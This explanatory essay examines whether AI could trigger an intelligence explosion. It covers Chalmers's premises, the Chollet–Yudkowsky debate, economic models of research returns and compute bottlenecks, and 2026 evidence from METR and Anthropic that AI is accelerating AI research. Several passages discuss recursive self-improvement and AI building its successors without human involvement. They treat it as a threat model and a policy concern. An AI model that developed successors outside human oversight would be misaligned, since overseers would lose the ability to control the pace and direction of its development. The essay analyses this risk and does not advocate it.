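In medicine, agriculture and most of engineering, the gain from faster thinking depends mainly on how many experiments good planning can avoid. Where experiments make up half the work, the gain may be only a few-fold. Speed helps least with problems where the work grows exponentially and no better method exists, single experiments that take years, and problems that need a concept the mind cannot form. A superintelligence that was only a fast human could therefore transform mathematics and software within months but still take years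 to finish testing its first new drug.

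## Whether an AI could turn its own improvement into more improvement

Research on AI is mostly programming and computer experiments, and a program can score many of the results automatically. Fast thinking should therefore speed it up more than medicine or farming. If an AI system did this research, each success would also produce a better researcher, which proving theorems would not do. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this feedback, and how far the explosion would go depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

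### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's reasoning premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He writes AI for a machine about as intelligent as a person, AI+ for one more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for one that exceeds the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. In outline:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
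3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Every step carries the condition that nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a ban or developers losing interest.

Chalmers supports premise 2 by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't adjust the process to get a mind twice as good. Engineers who have trained a neural network can train a bigger one, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

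Premise 3 rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. It is then 10% better at designing machines, so it builds one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 25th machine is about 11 times as intelligent as the people who started, and the 50th about 117 times. (No existing measure of intelligence has a true zero, so these percentages are only illustrative.)

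Chalmers acknowledges that the thesis could be false. There might be a maximum possible intelligence, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then level off at about 21%.

He thinks the returns would more likely grow, since small differences in ability among people seem to make large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is weak evidence about later generations, because Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still there to find. Someone equally able who joined a chip company today would make a much smaller difference.

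Chalmers also gives a version that does not mention intelligence. Suppose some ability G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it can build systems with more still, and another ability H tends to rise with G. If G explodes, so does H. For AI, G would be skill at AI research, and H might be skill at law, medicine or persuasion. This version does not require intelligence to be one capacity, but whether it is one could affect how widely the gains spread. If skill at AI research does not bring other skills with it, the feedback could produce a system that is superhuman at AI research but unremarkable at everything else, at least until its builders used it to work on those other skills.

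### Copying, inspecting and altering a mind

People have had general intelligence for tens of thousands of years without an intelligence explosion, so anyone arguing that AI could cause one has to explain what a machine could do that people can't. A person cannot copy their own brain, measure the connections in it or change them at will. Training a human researcher takes more than twenty years and starts again with each child.

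An AI model is a file of numbers, so once a company has trained a model that is a good AI researcher, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Engineers can record everything that happens inside the model as it works. They can also change a copy, test it against the original and delete it if it does worse, which nobody could do with a person.

These advantages are smaller in practice than they sound. Access to a model's billions of parameters is not enough to understand what they do, and a language model has no special insight into its own. Most large gains come from training a new model, which takes months in a large data centre, so an AI system mostly improves its successors and has to wait for each one to be trained. Better tools and faster code for running the model take less time to develop.

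In 2025, Google DeepMind reported an early example of an AI helping to speed up its own training. Its system AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, Google's language model, to write programs and keeps the ones that score best. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take about 70 gains of that size.

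### Chollet's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

In his 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet argues from the no-free-lunch theorem and also from the claim that intelligence depends on its situation. He says a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. He also says most of our problem-solving ability is in our civilisation rather than in our heads. He concludes that improving one brain, or one AI, would achieve little because its surroundings would hold it back.

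In his reply, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky agreed that minds need suitable surroundings but denied that this limits what a better mind could do. Children always grew up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. He argued that this doesn't rule out designing such a mind. In Go, he said, a talented person who had to reinvent the game alone could not beat a low-ranked professional, because Go knowledge is stored in old games and human teachers. Yet AlphaGo Zero learned the game by itself in three days. Yudkowsky added that human civilisation also taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

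Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself, so AlphaGo Zero is better evidence about mathematics and programming than about running a hospital. But AI research resembles Go in some respects because much of it consists of changing a program and measuring whether it improved.

Chollet also argued that very intelligent people rarely transform the world. He estimated that about seven million people have IQs over 150 and said that most of them lead ordinary lives. If a better brain were enough to set off an intelligence explosion, he reasoned, some of them should have achieved far more. He also noted that no individual, out of billions, had designed an intelligence greater than their own.

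People with IQs of 100 and 150 have brains of the same basic design and similar size, so comparing them shows little about a different kind of mind. Yudkowsky preferred to compare people with chimpanzees, where the difference in achievement is enormous. Even within the human range, the study of mathematically precocious children found that those with higher scores later earned more patents and doctorates. Chollet's point about individuals is stronger, but it does not apply to an AI company, which can run thousands of copies of a model and connect them to every published paper. Yudkowsky saw no reason to treat a single AI differently from a hundred that work together towards one goal.

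Chollet's last main argument is that science already improves itself. Scientists invent tools that help the next scientists, and the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years. But he estimates that progress in physics, mathematics and medicine has been roughly steady for decades. Each discovery makes the next one harder, and researchers spend more effort on communicating as their groups grow.

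Yudkowsky had offered an answer to this kind of argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains have stayed about the same throughout the history of science, so the record shows what happens when similar minds get better tools, not what would happen if the minds improved too. He compared the second case to chip designers whose brains ran on the chips they designed. His argument is a fair reason not to extrapolate from steady progress, but not evidence of an explosion. Better minds would still face harder problems, and the outcome depends on whether their ability or the difficulty grows faster.

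### Harder ideas and slow steps

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a fuller case for diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that people who predict accelerating growth over many generations of machines need strong evidence, because such growth is rare and usually stops soon.

His main evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Similar declines in output per researcher appear in farming and medicine.

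Thorstad also applies the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. AI research needs chips, electricity and time for experiments as well as ideas, so producing ideas faster would speed it up only so much. He points out that performance often rises much more slowly than the resources used, as in chess, so even exponential growth in computing might bring only steady growth in ability.

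Thorstad thinks Chalmers's example of Turing shows at most that a gain in ability can lead to further improvement once, and that supporters of an intelligence explosion would have to show the same for every later generation. This is a reasonable demand on anyone confident about an explosion. But the claim that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen, because a growing number of AI researchers could make up for the harder problems. Economists have a simple model for comparing the growth in researchers with the growth in difficulty.

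### A race between harder problems and more researchers

In this model, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research ever done. Software efficiency means how much useful work an AI program gets from a given amount of computing power. The model assumes that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. It works as follows:

- To double efficiency again, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.
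- After a doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast.
- The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

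| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 87 months | about 27 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | just over 3 years |

Progress speeds up if *r* is greater than 1 and slows down if *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 55 months, which is impossible. Program efficiency has a limit, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

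Thorstad's chip example looks different in this model. Between the early 1970s and the 2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If total research grew at about the same rate, *r* was roughly 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but a research force that grew with the technology would have more than made up for this. The chip industry did not explode, because faster chips didn't produce more engineers and each generation needed new factories.

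Estimates of *r* for AI software fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records. Their estimates for other kinds of software were often above 1 but much less certain. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, that *r* for AI is probably above 1. A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

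The range includes both an explosion and a slowdown, and more careful calculation would not narrow it much. Researchers have to estimate past research effort from rough figures such as staff numbers or published papers. Measures of efficiency also leave out improvements that make a model more capable without making it cheaper to run. The most serious problem is that AI companies bought far more computing power during the same years. If some of their software progress came from running more experiments, the data overstate what extra researchers would achieve with a fixed number of chips.

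### Whether researchers can stand in for computing power

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra researchers can keep making up for a shortage of computers. If it is below 1, progress reaches a ceiling that no number of researchers can lift. With computing power fixed, and both inputs equally important at the start, the formula for the pace of research is:

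pace = (½ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

L is the amount of research work compared with today, so L = 30 means 30 times as much.

| σ | Pace with 30 times the research work | Pace with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 12 times | about 330 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 2.0 times |
| Close to 0 | no change | no change |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first calculation gave 2.58. Their second gave −0.10, effectively zero, after allowing for the possibility that researchers learn most from experiments close in size to the largest current models, which have become far more expensive. A thousand copies of a good researcher for every one today would transform the field if the first result is right, but a shortage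 of computers would hold them up if the second is.

The two results disagree because nobody knows how much a small experiment shows about a large model. Data from four companies are also too limited to decide between them. An AI researcher could try to get around the limit by designing better small experiments, but some effects might appear only in full-size models.

A similar disagreement arose over Anthropic's own work in 2026. Staff estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, but the company thought that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold gain. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain in researchers' speed would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of the amount of research work, that power is about 0.19 by Anthropic's figure and about 0.40 by Greenblatt's.

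In a July note, METR (2026) applied the same kind of formula to the two parts of a researcher's job, writing code and everything else. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. METR calculates that if more code can hardly replace the rest of the job (σ below about 0.5), writing code must have become at least 23 times as fast.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and now produce eight times as much of it. If σ is 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times as fast, and researchers would spend only about 17% of their time on it and get about 2.7 times as much done in total. If σ is 2, coding would have to be only about 4.8 times as fast, and they would get about 2.9 times as much done. Either way, an eightfold rise in code is consistent with a research team that works nearly three times as fast. This assumes that the extra code is as useful as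 the old code and that people divide their time sensibly. It also leaves out time spent waiting for computers.

### Breaks in the trend

AI capability scores began rising faster in 2024 on both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons, as we would expect if AI were already speeding up AI research. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. But AI was writing only short pieces of code for its developers then, so it probably didn't cause much of the speedup. Reasoning models and the reinforcement learning behind them are a more likely cause.

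A new method may speed up progress only for a while. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of tasks models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been able to quickly multiply the computing power they used for reinforcement learning because they started with little. Once that amount became a large share of their total computing power, it could grow only as fast as the total.

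Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, started an argument about whether AI had begun to speed up AI progress. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index, had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, a level the trend would have reached roughly five months later. Progress had become between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on which earlier model is treated as the turning point.

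Sceptics replied that one model was not enough to show a trend. Mythos Preview was larger than the Opus models before it, so part of the jump might have been a one-time gain from size. Anthropic credited human research for the jump. Nine days later it announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only about one point above the old line. This was also a weak test, because developers must have finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could help them.

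Later models weakened the sceptics' case. From August to October 2026, METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying confidential data at Anthropic, including scores for unreleased models. They found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

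The size of the change is less certain than its existence. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. The AECI also mainly covers tasks with clear answers, and Lewis's doubts about whether its points are equal in size apply to any claim that progress has doubled.

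METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It concluded that AI's help probably accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80% by October 2026, although other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation. Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said that publishing the causes would help others go faster, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

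### What AI does inside a laboratory

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed public account of AI's share of the work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

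Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not carry over well to full-sized models.

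Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, and asked Claude what it would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. This shows improvement between models, although Claude was also the judge. It does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

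Staff estimates of their own productivity gains are less reliable. In an optional multiple-choice poll of 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026, the typical answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. By the autumn, people using the company's best internal model estimated a gain of about 12 times, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

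In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that such surveys gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the experiment shows how wrong such impressions can be.

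In a 2026 METR survey, people typically said that AI made them three times as fast at work but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Much of what people do faster with AI is work they would otherwise have left undone because it mattered less.

### Speeding up research and closing the loop

All of this is evidence that AI speeds up research that people direct. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense needs AI systems that design their successors, which then design better ones, without depending on people at any step. Company leaders sometimes use "recursive self-improvement" for both. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that it was "starting to happen" across the industry, meaning AI's growing part in building the next generation. *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that can develop its successor entirely on its own, and states that "We are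 not there yet".

METR's findings fit that second statement. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR concluded AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. METR saw some signs, however, that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Improving an AI model takes many kinds of work. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists some of the people involved, such as theorists, programmers, engineers who scale up small experiments, people who look for new training data and safety teams. AI may soon do all of a programmer's coding, but it may take longer to learn to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. The article also notes that designing algorithms seemed relatively safe from automation until AlphaEvolve began doing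 it.

Partial automation could still have large effects. *When AI builds itself* argues that if people only set directions, which is a few percent of the work, each of them can steer far more research. By Amdahl's law, if 5% of the work still takes people as long as before, research can go at most 20 times as fast until AI takes over that 5% too.

Anthropic responds to the view that choosing problems matters most by arguing that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, it says, progress consists mostly of making things bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. This describes the past few years fairly, but each round of that work also used more computing power than the last. Anthropic accepts that a shortage of chips or energy could stall progress but thinks this unlikely. METR saw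 no sign of a serious bottleneck in the following 12 months, but it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as it received more data.

Forecasts depend on whether the speed-up causes further speed-ups. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the pace instead doubled and then stayed constant, ten years of expected progress would take five. METR measured one increase in speed, and it would take several more to tell whether *r* in the earlier model is above 1 when AI does the work.

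Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this situation, which is crossed when AI's help makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its threshold for early warning. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version of that risk report understated the acceleration. This is some evidence that AI companies don't only exaggerate their progress, although Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and had reasons to impress investors.

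The companies expect the remaining steps to come soon. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could create its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei proposed legal "speed limits" on full recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and that the wait could get longer.

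### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers have found no consensus. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, Katja Grace and colleagues asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Most of those who answered the question gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, but many thought it unlikely. They answered before AI could do much programming without help.

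In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting developers to working as a developer itself, but disagreed about what would happen next. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal data that academics do not, but they also work where progress has been fastest and have more reason to believe it will continue.
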